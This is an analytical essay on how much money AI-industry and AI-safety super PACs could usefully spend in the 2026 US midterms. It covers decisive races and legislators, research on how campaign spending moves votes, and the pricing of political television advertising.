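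Fairshake's record again shows how much a group's win rate depends on which races it chooses. The group claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She treats the result in competitive races as evidence of failure, which goes a little too far. A win rate doesn't show how many results the money changed, and 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans, whom Fairshake mostly backed. Without the money, its candidates might have won only seven of the competitive races, or they might still have won ten. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare similar races with and without the spending, or run experiments.

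Heavy spending can also go to a candidate who loses. In the campaign's last weeks, Leading the Future and a new super PAC closely linked to it supported Darline Graham, the Republican senator whom Donald Trump had picked for South Carolina's seat. They spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The advertising may have won Graham some votes, but not enough to keep the seat.

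Public First had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in a Republican primary in Alabama, in a district that the legislature had redrawn to favour his party. He won the nomination but lost in November, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), so the primary win was worth much less than it would have been in a safe seat.

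### From a seat to a vote

Even candidates who win may not do what their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails to ensure that AI development "happens carefully and transparently". His case is weaker evidence, because such guardrails could be compatible with the single national rulebook that Leading the Future wants. Neither man has yet had to vote on a major AI bill in his new office.

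Changing a vote can cost much more than a campaign. Suppose that spending $2 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points, and that the candidate would vote differently from the opponent on half of the AI bills that matter. The spending then changes an expected 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 votes per bill on average, which is $80 million per changed vote. These numbers are invented, and a smaller effect on the election would raise the cost further.

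Backing people who have already taken risks for AI legislation can improve the odds. Rutinel and Wiener wrote two of the most far-reaching state laws before running for Congress, while many of Leading the Future's safe-seat candidates had little record on AI. Legislators who have taken such risks are also more likely to become champions, who draft bills, recruit co-sponsors and bargain with committee chairs. The invented calculation above leaves out this work, which could make a few champions worth a price per seat that would be far too high for ordinary votes.

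Both networks have reasons to support sitting legislators who champion their positions. Public First spent more than $1.6 million on the primary of Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI. It also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Leading the Future described its support for the California Republican Jay Obernolte as "standing behind proven legislative champions", according to Fox News. Such support may make sense even if the member was going to win anyway, but there are few such members.

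### Which legislators decide

Congress has 535 voting members, but only some have much influence on an AI bill. The main committees for a general bill are Energy and Commerce in the House and Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate, which together have about 80 members. The two Judiciary committees handle questions such as liability, and the House Science Committee oversees the federal body that develops technical standards for AI. The two Armed Services committees write the annual defence bill, to which members often attach unrelated measures.

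The chairs and senior minority members of these seven committees make 14 people. Adding the Speaker, the House majority and minority leaders, and the two Senate party leaders brings the total to 19, and half a dozen subcommittee chairs bring it to about 25. Democrats won both chambers (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so these committees will have Democratic chairs from January. Few of those chairs will owe their position to AI money, because most rise by seniority in safe seats.

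The remaining people who matter are senators whose votes could bring a bill to the 60 needed to end debate on most legislation. Democrats entered the election with 47 seats. If they kept all of those, the six Republican losses that White lists would bring them to 53, and North Carolina, which Crystal Ball rated likely Democratic, would make 54. A bill that every Democrat supports would then need six or seven Republican votes. Supporters would have to approach perhaps 15 to 20 Republicans, because many will refuse. Adding these senators to the 25 gives 40 to 45 legislators whose position matters most, plus a few champions.

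### Passing a bill and blocking one

A bill has to get through every stage, while its opponents need to stop it only once.

| Stage | Enough to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | A willing chair and a majority | The chair |
| House floor | 218 members, if all vote | The Speaker, or 218 members |
| Senate floor | 60 senators | 41 senators |
| President | A signature, or 290 representatives and 67 senators | A veto, with 34 senators or 146 representatives |

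Passing a law over a united opposition takes 278 votes, 218 in the House and 60 in the Senate, and a president willing to sign. Forty-one senators can block it, and sometimes one committee chair can. A petition signed by 218 House members can force a bill past a chair or the Speaker, but this rarely succeeds. If the president vetoes a bill, supporters need 67 senators to override the veto, which would mean 13 or 14 Republicans in the new Senate.

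The effect on a donor's returns is easier to see with probabilities. Suppose a bill faces five independent hurdles, the committee and the floor in each chamber and then the president, and has a 70% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

If supporters make clearing one hurdle certain, the overall chance rises only to 24%. To double it, they would have to raise the odds of clearing each of the five to about 80%. Opponents can halve it by cutting the odds at any one hurdle to 35%. Real hurdles aren't independent, since public pressure can help at several of them at once, but progress at one is always worth more when the others are easier to clear. Here too, returns may not fall from the first dollar, because the sixth Republican senator can be worth far more than the first.

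The crypto industry's super PACs had helped elect many friendly legislators by 2026. The CLARITY Act, the market-structure bill the industry had sought for years, still stalled in September because it couldn't get 60 Senate votes, according to IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'*. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

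The same rule restrains Leading the Future. The network wants Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws, which the AI safety side only has to block. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. AI safety donors who want to protect state laws need 41 senators, and Democrats alone could supply them if most voted together. Passing new federal safety law is a much larger undertaking. It offers more places to spend money, but any particular dollar is less likely to matter.

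### State offices

States have passed most of the important AI laws so far, and their procedures are usually simpler than Congress's. A bill generally needs a majority in two chambers and the governor's signature, with no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule. Thirty-six states elected governors in 2026, and Crystal Ball rated three of the races toss-ups on 20 October. Only some states matter much for AI. California, New York, Colorado and Utah have produced prominent bills, and Texas and Florida are large enough to influence what companies do elsewhere. The governor, two legislative leaders and two likely sponsors in each of these six states add up to about 30 people.

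AI money had already reached state races by summer. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large tech companies, counted more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his June race for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). State legislators who support AI safety can also run for Congress later, as Wiener and Rutinel did. But a federal law overriding state rules would remove much of the value of winning these offices, so state spending is worth most while 41 U.S. senators are willing to block such a law.

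### Can money make the list longer?

The decisive races are those that existed in 2026, but a donor with more money and time could create others. A primary between two candidates who don't care about AI becomes decisive if a credible AI safety candidate enters it. The record is encouraging but very small. Three candidates who had written prominent state AI laws ran for Congress with Public First's help and two won, though both were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats.

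Besides money, a recruit needs local standing and a seat that is open or weakly held, and must decide to run about a year before the primary. If about 20 of the 28 close primaries lacked a candidate who cared about AI, and recruiters could find a good one for a third to a half of them, that would add seven to ten races. General elections might add a few more. A reasonable guess is that recruiting would add 10 to 15 decisive races in 2028, for a total of 16 to 40. Donors would have to pay for much of that recruiting in 2027. Even then, the number of decisive races would only double or triple, while the money available to AI donors might grow far more.

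Money can also persuade members who are already in office. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes the networks' spending as partly a message to legislators, and one expensive race can reach hundreds of them. Counting only decisive races would then understate how much money elections can usefully absorb. But in the 2026 NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. If he is right, AI safety donors would now gain less by paying to persuade Democrats, because many are already moving toward their position.

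Republican support is harder to win. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to Fortune's tally in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so there are fewer potential allies in the party that has to supply the last six or seven Senate votes. Election money also reaches senators slowly, because only about a third of them face voters every two years, and a Republican who won a full term in November won't face them again until 2032.

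## How votes respond to campaign spending

Extra spending in a decisive race is useful only as long as it wins more votes. More than 5,000 challengers ran for the House in general elections between 1972 and 2006. About half of them spent less than $100,000, and only one of those won, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Does Money Buy Elections* (2009). The institute, which opposes limits on campaign money, concludes that candidates need a minimum sum to compete. That may well be true, but the figures would look much the same if spending had no effect on votes.

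### Why winners tend to have more money

Donors prefer candidates who have a chance of winning. A popular mayor who runs against a weak incumbent attracts votes and donations for the same reasons. Levitt (1994) pointed out in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* that strong challengers would therefore have more money and more votes than weak ones even if spending had no effect on votes.

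For incumbents, the bias instead makes spending look less effective than it is. Incumbents hardly need to spend when they are safe and raise all they can when they are threatened, so the biggest spenders often do worst. This may partly explain why Jacobson, in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, found that challengers' spending mattered much more than incumbents' in the 1972 and 1974 elections.

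Levitt got round the problem by studying pairs of candidates who faced each other more than once. When the same challenger meets the same incumbent in the same district, their talents and the district's politics stay roughly constant, and subtracting the first result from the second removes them:

change in vote share = β × change in spending + change in everything else

Levitt estimated that an extra dollar of spending by a challenger has roughly a tenth of the effect on votes that earlier studies had found. He concluded that campaign spending has an extremely small effect, regardless of who spends the money.

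Rematches are an unusual sample, though. Voters already know the challenger, so advertising can tell them less the second time. A challenger may also raise more money for the rematch because the incumbent has had a scandal, which would make money look more effective than it is. Other methods give different answers. *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes* uses instrumental variables, a technique that counts only differences in spending whose causes are unrelated to a candidate's appeal. By that estimate, incumbents' spending does win votes, enough that equal budgets might significantly raise the number of incumbents who lose.

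### Advertising and voter contact in general elections

A campaign's total spending includes offices, staff and fundraising, so later researchers have often studied advertising or personal contact with voters instead. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used the boundaries between American media markets. Each county belongs to a market, a group of counties that receive the same local television stations, and campaigns buy advertising for a whole market at once. Two neighbouring counties can therefore get very different amounts of advertising for reasons that have little to do with their own voters. For example, Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois are both rural, with about 22,000 people each. Fayette is in the St Louis market, which also serves voters in Missouri, a closely fought state in 2008. Stations in the St Louis market showed thousands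 of presidential advertisements in the 60 days before that election, while stations in Shelby's market showed fewer than 20.

Spenkuch and Toniatti used nearly 6,000 local contrasts of this kind from the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. When the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the vote margin shifted toward the more advertised candidate by about half a percentage point. Total turnout barely changed. Advertising seemed to work largely by changing which party's supporters voted.

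They estimate a cost of about $170 per persuaded voter by dividing the $366 million that the 2008 candidates spent on television advertising by the roughly 2.2 million voting decisions it affected. That is an average over both campaigns' entire television budgets, and persuading the last voter could have cost far more.

Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, used an experiment to measure how quickly the effect of advertising fades, which comparing counties on election day can't show. Early in Governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign in Texas, the campaign had about $2 million of television and radio advertising to place. The researchers randomised when it began in each media market and how much television advertising each market got, then tracked opinion with surveys. Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points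 higher in the weeks when the advertisements ran, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised experiments. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, or effectively nothing.

A week at full volume cost about $3 million, which J-PAL calculates as less than $5 per voter persuaded in a state with 14 million voters. But keeping those voters for ten weeks would have required continued advertising at a total cost of $30 million, or about $43 per voter, even if the ads had stayed equally effective. If effects fade this fast, how much money a race can usefully absorb depends mostly on what a campaign can usefully buy in the last few weeks, when airtime is scarcest. Early and postal voting lengthen that period somewhat, and early advertising may still attract donors or discourage rivals.

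For other kinds of contact, the estimates are lower still. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly selected voters and left the rest alone. It also reports nine new experiments that Kalla and Broockman ran with Working America, a canvassing organisation. In both sets, the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain this result, because an opponent can't know which voters the researchers picked and so can't reply only to them. Most of the evidence is on mail, phone calls and canvassing. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for television and online advertising is also zero, but they had less evidence on those.

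They found two exceptions. Contact many months before an election changed minds, but the effect wore off before anyone voted. Contact also worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side put great effort into finding the voters who would object to it. In one state, Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by relying on polls and intuition (Kalla and Broockman 2017, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*).

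Positions on AI could be of this kind. Many voters distrust AI, so a candidate may be able to hurt an opponent by tying them to the AI industry, as Annie Andrews tried to do in South Carolina. She won, but it was such a bad year for Republicans that her win can't show how many votes the attack moved.

An average near zero could also hide a few advertisements that work very well. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, looked for them during the 2016 presidential campaign, running 59 experiments on 34,000 people with 49 of the campaign's advertisements. The effects were small regardless of the sponsor, the message or the viewer's party. (*Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight wrong figures in the paper, none of which changes its conclusions.) Those experiments relied on survey answers. Coppock, Green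 and Porter (2022) used real votes, randomising where digital advertisements appeared and comparing precinct results. Viewers saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times, but the Democratic vote share hardly moved.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that one more presidential advertisement changes the behaviour of one to three in every 10,000 people who aren't already voting for the candidate. Most experiments are far too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero, but across a country such effects add up to millions of voting decisions.

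### Less prominent offices

Presidential candidates are probably the hardest to advertise for, because nearly everyone already has an opinion of them. The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared the presidency with other offices, using data from more than 4,500 general-election races between 2000 and 2018. They compared places across media-market borders and followed the same counties from one election to the next. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* quotes them on the "significant limitations" of what anyone knows about television advertising. The table gives the gain from showing 100 more advertisements than the opponent in the last two months.

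| Office | Gain in share of the two-party vote |
|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 points |
| US Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points |

The estimated cost per vote is about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. At $200 a vote, a $2 million advantage in a Senate race gains about 10,000 votes.

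Voters seem to respond more to advertising in lesser races because they know less about the candidates. On average, 47% of people in one set of national surveys couldn't place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. Advertising reduced that ignorance about 16 times as much in House races as in presidential ones. It had no consistent effect on which party's supporters voted, so Sides and his co-authors think it mainly persuades. Spenkuch and Toniatti think it mainly changes who turns out. If advertising wins votes by telling people who the candidates are, it should work best where voters know least, and the gains should shrink once most of them know, which would limit how much money a race can usefully absorb.

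The effects were still small in absolute terms. Going from a huge disadvantage in advertising to a huge advantage moved the vote in a House race by about 0.9 points. A shift that size decides very few general elections, which is one reason to look at primaries instead.

### Primaries

The AI groups put about three-quarters of their 2026 election money into primaries, where there is good theoretical reason to expect it to have more effect. In November, a Democrat who sees a persuasive attack on the Democratic candidate will usually vote for that candidate anyway. In a primary, all the candidates share a party label, many are unknown, and news coverage is often thin. Kalla and Broockman argue that advertising and voter contact fail in general elections because voters already know each candidate's party and have heard the arguments from the media. They report that campaigns did have meaningful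 persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

This is the best direct evidence on primaries, but it isn't very strong. All 49 experiments in Kalla and Broockman's headline result concern general elections, so the finding on primaries rests on other, less central evidence. This evidence is much stronger support for an effect above zero than for an effect of any particular size. It also doesn't show what happens when a super PAC spends $8 million in one district, as Leading the Future did against Alex Bores. Kalla and Broockman warn that the effects of early contact may fade before a primary, as they do before a general election.

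Researchers would find it hard to get much better estimates with the methods that work for presidential races. Many House districts lie inside a single media market, so researchers can't compare voters on either side of a market border, and a primary candidate's vote in each area depends heavily on how well known the candidate is there. The 2026 results can't provide better estimates either, because the AI groups chose which races to enter.

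Some primaries also resemble general elections. An endorsement from Donald Trump can guide Republican primary voters almost as well as a party label, and an incumbent may already be well known. In California, the top two primary candidates advance regardless of party, so a general election can be between two Democrats and work more like a primary. Advertising should help a candidate most when all the candidates are unknown and no opponent has a dominant endorsement. The effect per viewer is likely to be clearly larger in such a race than in a House general election, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much larger.

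A larger effect per viewer doesn't guarantee a lower cost per vote, because television reaches everyone in the market, and only a small fraction of them may vote in one party's primary in one district. Finding existing supporters and getting them to vote can be cheaper. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite experiments in which door-to-door canvassing or volunteer phone calls produced an extra vote for $30 to $50, compared with $100 to $200 for mail or good commercial phone banks. But they note that the cheaper methods are hard to expand. These methods also use little money. Getting 3,000 more supporters to the polls at $50 each would cost $150,000, so a donor with millions to spend in one district would soon have to turn back to advertising.

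### A response curve for one primary

A simple way to describe falling returns is

g(x) = a ln(1 + x/b)

where g is the gain in a candidate's vote share, in percentage points, and x is what supporters spend, in millions of dollars, assuming that the opponent's spending doesn't change. The marginal return is then

g′(x) = a / (b + x)

The first dollar's return is a/b, and the return falls to half that when spending x reaches b, so a race with a small b saturates quickly. The constant a sets the overall scale. Each time b + x doubles, the candidate gains about 0.7a points. An unknown candidate with a good message should have a high a, and a famous incumbent a low one.

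In an invented House primary with two little-known candidates and 100,000 voters, one percentage point is 1,000 votes. If a is 4 points and b is $1 million, the first million dollars adds 4 ln 2, or about 2.8 points. The table also includes a second invented curve, with b at $5 million and a raised to 15.2 points so that the first million has the same effect.

| | Votes gained, b = $1m | Cost per vote | Votes gained, b = $5m | Cost per vote |
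|---|---|---|---|---|
| First million | 2,773 | $361 | 2,773 | $361 |
| Fifth million | 729 | $1,371 | 1,602 | $624 |
| Fifteenth million | 258 | $3,874 | 780 | $1,282 |

On the first curve, spending all $15 million gains about 11,100 votes, at an average cost of roughly $1,350 each. The votes gained with the last $1 million cost nearly three times that.

The comparison between the curves matters more than the numbers in either one. They match for the first million dollars, so even a perfect experiment at that level couldn't distinguish them, but by the fifteenth million they differ by a factor of three. The second curve implies a total gain of 21 points, which seems too much for advertising alone, but no study of primaries rules it out.

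The general-election studies don't settle how the effect of an extra dollar changes as spending rises. Levitt estimated an average effect across the amounts candidates actually spent. Kalla and Broockman compared voters who received contact with voters who didn't, which can't show what a tenth contact would add. Spenkuch and Toniatti found suggestive evidence of roughly constant returns, but their main estimates assume that every advertisement has the same effect, and they note that the effect must eventually fall to zero because the number of voters is limited. Sides and his co-authors also found nearly constant returns, which fell only at very high levels of advertising. But opposing candidates usually match each other's advertising at those levels, so the data contain few cases where one candidate had a very large advantage.

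Taken at face value, these results suggest that returns in a large general election stay low but decline slowly. A House primary probably saturates sooner, because each million dollars is spent on far fewer voters and because much of the gain comes from introducing the candidate, which a campaign can do only once. This reasoning supports the logarithmic curve but does not measure it. The curve also leaves out any minimum spending a campaign must reach before its advertising starts to work.

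### When a small shift is worth buying

Spending with small effects can still be worthwhile if the race is close enough. Coppock says in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that the effects his team measured "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election." A donor may also care a great deal about who wins the seat.

To see when this holds, suppose forecasts of the primary's final margin typically miss by 10 points in either direction. If the forecast is a tie, each point added to the candidate's lead raises their chance of winning by about four percentage points. On the first curve, the fifteenth million dollars wins 258 votes. If all those votes come from the opponent, the lead grows by about 0.5 points and the chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points. Dividing $1 million by 0.021 gives $49 million per seat. The table repeats the calculation for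 other cases, using a normal distribution for the forecast error.

| Cost per expected seat | First million | Fifth million | Fifteenth million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast tied just before this million | $4.8m | $17m | $49m |
| Candidate 20 points behind just before this million | $19m | $110m | $340m |
| Forecast tied before any spending, and the opponent doesn't respond | $4.8m | $43m | $540m |

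The objection is right about the first row. Let V be the most the donor would pay for the seat, in millions of dollars, given what else the money could do. In a race that is still tied, the donor should go on spending until

x* ≈ 0.32V − 1

That is about $5 million if the seat is worth $20 million, $15 million if it is worth $50 million, and $31 million if it is worth $100 million.

The objection is weakest in the last row, because a close race doesn't stay close if one side spends heavily and the other doesn't respond. The candidate in this example starts tied and leads by almost 22 points after spending $14 million, so the fifteenth million adds almost nothing to the chance of winning. Very large sums make sense only if the candidate started far behind or an opponent's spending keeps the race close.

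The same reasoning can favour a Senate general election. At $200 a vote, $1 million gains 5,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total in a state with 2.5 million voters. If the forecast is a tie and typically misses by five points, that raises the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points if the new votes come from people who would have stayed home, and by 3.2 if they come from the opponent. The cost per extra seat won is then $31 million to $63 million, about the same as for the fifteenth million dollars spent in the tied primary, and a Senate term lasts six years. But the $200 is an average from elections up to 2018, and the parties now spend so much on the closest Senate races that another million probably gains fewer votes.

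A donor also has to weigh each valuable seat against the others. On the first curve, putting $15 million into one primary that starts as a tie raises the expected number of wins by about 0.49, while putting $1 million into each of 15 such primaries raises it by about 3.2. A donor should therefore put a few million dollars into every decisive race before putting a fifteenth million into any of them, unless one seat is worth far more than the rest. There were at most about 25 decisive races in 2026, so spending $5 million on each would have taken at most about $125 million.

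## The price and supply of advertising space

Putting $5 million into each decisive race makes sense only if it can buy enough good advertising. A local television station has a limited number of commercial breaks a day, and political buyers mostly want to advertise in the same few weeks.

### How stations sell political airtime

Buyers measure television audiences in rating points. One point is 1% of the target audience in a market, as the advertising firm Adwave explains. Over a whole campaign,

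rating points = percentage of the audience reached × average number of viewings

A thousand points could mean that everyone in the market saw an advertisement ten times, or that half saw it 20 times and the rest never saw it. Stations often quote a price per point, while streaming services usually quote a price per thousand impressions, where one impression is one showing to one viewer.

Candidates have a legal right to low advertising prices close to an election. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, restated the rule in March (FCC 2026). For 45 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, a station may charge a candidate no more than its "lowest unit charge", the least that any advertiser pays for the same class and amount of time in the same period. Classes differ partly in whether the slot is guaranteed, and an advertiser can pay less for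 one that the station may resell to a higher bidder. Federal candidates can also insist that a station sell them a reasonable amount of time. Super PACs have no right to the low price, and a station may refuse to sell them time.

The FCC's March guidance extended the low price to joint fundraising committees and to party advertisements that a candidate helps plan. Democratic candidates sued and won in an appeals court, but the Supreme Court left the policy in force for the midterms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court sides with Republicans in dispute over cost of campaign ads* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the policy as covering super PACs too, but the FCC's text doesn't cover their independent expenditures. Since parties may now coordinate spending with candidates without limit, a dollar given to a party can buy much more airtime than a dollar given to a super PAC,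 though the donor can't choose which candidates it helps.

### How much more super PACs pay

The best measurement comes from *Price discrimination in political advertising* (Moshary, 2020), which used the prices that stations filed with the FCC during the 2012 presidential election. Outside groups paid 32% more than the regulated candidate price. In an earlier version, *Price Discrimination across PACs and the Consequences of Political Advertising Regulation* (Moshary, 2015), the estimated gap was 40%, and the price per viewer rose as election day approached. Stations seemed to charge groups more for the viewers those groups valued most, and Moshary found little sign that stations favoured a party. If that is right, a rich group in a hurry should expect to pay more than the average.

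The gaps also vary widely around the average. The Sunlight Foundation's *Las Vegas* (2012) found that candidates there paid 38.5% less than the typical price in late 2012, so buyers at the typical price paid about 1.6 times as much as candidates. TVNewsCheck's *Super PACs Pay Up To 4X More For TV Spots* found gaps of up to four times in three swing-state markets that year.

Later estimates are mostly higher. An industry forecast by KPI put the median at 2.31 times the candidate price in 2022. The ratio reached three to one by election day in 2024, according to The Downballot's *Why the GOP's spending advantage is nowhere near as big*, which cites Jacob Rubashkin of the newsletter Inside Elections. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, super PACs were paying more than twice the candidate price by the second week of September, and an unnamed Democrat later claimed a ratio of up to five to one. KSL's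 *Supreme Court preserves parties' access to cheap ads, siding with Republicans* gives the Republican Senate committee's figure of three to 13 times. That figure deserves less weight because the committee was arguing for its own discount.

The earlier comparison of hard money with super PAC money, which assumed that a super PAC pays double for advertising space, is therefore reasonable for an ordinary race. Double is probably too low for the last weeks of a close Senate race.

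### A record total and a crowded market

Political advertisers spent $12.06 billion in the 2025–26 cycle, according to the tracking firm AdImpact, 8% more than in the 2024 presidential cycle. The table takes its breakdown by medium from To Pontiki's *ΜΜΕ ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report of AdImpact's figures, and its totals by office from Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026). The last office figure is the total minus the others. It is probably mostly spending on state legislative races, for which AdImpact's *Political Projection Report* (2026) had forecast $698 million.

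| Medium | Spending | Office | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | $5.85bn | US Senate | $3.39bn |
| Streaming television | $2.66bn | Other down-ballot contests | $3.02bn |
| Other digital | $1.91bn | Governor | $2.61bn |
| Cable | $1.28bn | US House | $2.44bn |
| Radio | $0.28bn | Remainder | $0.6bn |
| Satellite | $0.08bn | | |

The AI groups' $79 million would be 0.7% of the total, or 1.4% of the House and Senate figures, even if they had spent all of it on advertising. Ten times as much would be under 7% of the total. These shares are a poor guide to how much room AI donors have, because nobody buys advertising from a national pool. Seven states accounted for nearly half of the money, and the Texas Senate race alone accounted for $600 million.

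Lansing, Michigan, was one of the crowded markets. It ranks only 117th in the country, with about 266,000 television households, but it had a close Senate race and a close House race. By late September, political advertisers had booked about $39 million on its four commercial stations, according to WKAR's *Lansing-Jackson TV market has booked $39 million in political ads* (2026). That was about $147 per household, five weeks before the election. Nationally, broadcast spending over the two-year cycle was roughly $47 per household, assuming 125 million television households.

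Two of the Lansing stations had sold more than 20,000 spots for about $30 million, or just under $1,500 each. In Moshary's 2012 sample, the average advertisement cost $1,260 and reached about 229,000 viewers. Lansing advertisers paid more per spot, before adjusting for inflation, in a market with only slightly more than 229,000 households.

### When a new buyer arrives late

A super PAC that enters such a market in October has to outbid other advertisers. Stations can make room by displacing car dealers and other commercial advertisers, which is easier when commercial demand is weak. KPI reports that commercial television advertising fell 14.4% in 2025 and thought this could lower the outside-group premium to a little over two. But the commercial advertisers who remain value their slots more, so each further slot costs more to free. The candidate discount may also reduce supply slightly.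 A cheap sale to a car dealer lowers the price that candidates pay, so stations have a reason to leave some time unsold. Moshary estimated with a 2015 model that this removes about 7% of advertising time.

The new advertisements reach many of the same people again. Assuming each of the 20,000 Lansing spots reached 3% of households, the average household would see 600 political advertisements on those two stations alone. Josh Hovey, a Lansing public relations consultant, told WKAR that people need to hear a message eight to ten times before it sinks in. By that rule of thumb, 600 advertisements are enough for 60 separate messages at ten viewings each.

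In Texas, groups supporting the Republican Ken Paxton reserved more than $94 million of advertising for September, against about $20 million for the Democrat James Talarico, according to NHPR's *Republican 'cavalry' arrives with a Trump-backed $150 million ad blitz* (2026). If Paxton's side paid twice as much per ad, its nearly five-to-one advantage in dollars bought only about 2.3 times as much advertising. Talarico's three-point lead in the polls hadn't moved by early October, according to The Downballot. The advertising may still have helped Paxton, since Talarico's lead might otherwise have grown.

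This example shows what $1 million buys at different prices. Suppose a market has two million adults, so one rating point is 20,000 impressions. Candidates pay $500 per point at the start of the 60-day window, as in Adwave's illustration, and, by assumption, 25% more in the final week. Super PACs pay the multiples reported above.

| Buyer | Price per point | Rating points | Impressions | Viewings per adult |
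|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, early | $500 | 2,000 | 40m | 20 |
| Super PAC, early, at 1.32 times | $660 | 1,515 | 30m | 15 |
| Candidate, late | $625 | 1,600 | 32m | 16 |
| Super PAC, late, at 1.32 times | $825 | 1,212 | 24m | 12 |
| Super PAC, late, at 2.31 times | $1,444 | 693 | 14m | 7 |
| Super PAC, late, at 3 times | $1,875 | 533 | 11m | 5 |
| Super PAC, late, at 5 times | $3,125 | 320 | 6m | 3 |

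A super PAC that buys late, at three times the candidate price, gets about a quarter as much advertising as a candidate who buys early. By Hovey's rule, that may be too little for even one message to sink in, while the candidate has bought enough for two.

The effect of an advertisement fades quickly, so it is often best for a group to reserve airtime early and use it late. But it is hard to know by summer which races will be close in November. Political groups often cancel reservations when a race looks lost, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

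High prices reduce what a donor gets more than they reduce the amount worth spending. Suppose the first response curve for the invented House primary describes spending at candidate prices. A super PAC paying m times as much then gains

g(x) = a ln(1 + x/(mb))

and, in a race that stays tied, it should stop at about 0.32V − m instead of 0.32V − 1. For a seat worth $50 million, tripling the price lowers the stopping point only from $15 million to $13 million, but the gain in vote share falls from 11.1 points to 6.7. This assumes that the group's own buying doesn't raise the price further. In a small market it would, and the group should stop sooner.

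### What else the money can buy

A group that finds television too expensive can move to streaming, mail, texts or canvassing. These channels can aim at individual voters or households, so they are efficient but run out of useful targets sooner. The next table shows what a heavy programme would cost in a House primary with 100,000 voters, based entirely on assumed prices and quantities.

| Channel | Programme | Cost |
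|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 40 showings per voter at $40 per thousand | $160,000 |
| Mail | 12 pieces per voter at 75 cents | $900,000 |
| Texts | 15 per voter at 4 cents | $60,000 |
| Canvassing | One conversation with half the voters at $15 | $750,000 |

The total is about $1.9 million. Doubling every price would bring it to $3.7 million, still less than the $5 million that each decisive race might receive.

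Streaming suits super PACs because candidates' discount on broadcast advertising doesn't extend to digital platforms, a gap that the Brennan Center (2018) wanted Congress to close. Its main limit is that buyers can never completely match a list of voters to households that use a streaming service with advertisements. Campaigns also tend to buy streaming advertisements on top of television ones. By late October, streaming spending had more than doubled since the 2022 cycle, and broadcast spending had grown by 21%, according to TheWrap's *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion*.

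Mail reaches nearly every registered voter, but printing and delivery take time, so a campaign can't use it to answer an attack in the last few days before an election. Voters can also throw leaflets away, however many they receive. Texts are cheap and fast, but recipients can opt out, and phone carriers can block senders who draw complaints. For canvassing, if one person manages 100 conversations a week, the programme in the table needs 100 canvassers for five weeks, and a group that arrived late would have to recruit and train them almost immediately.

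Campaigns also turned to online creators in 2026. Digiday's *The midterm elections offer a window into media buying for '28* reports one count in which 923 posts by Democratic-leaning creators drew 330 million views. But a creator's audience may be spread across the country, which is little help to a campaign in a single district, and followers may stop trusting a creator who is paid to express opinions.

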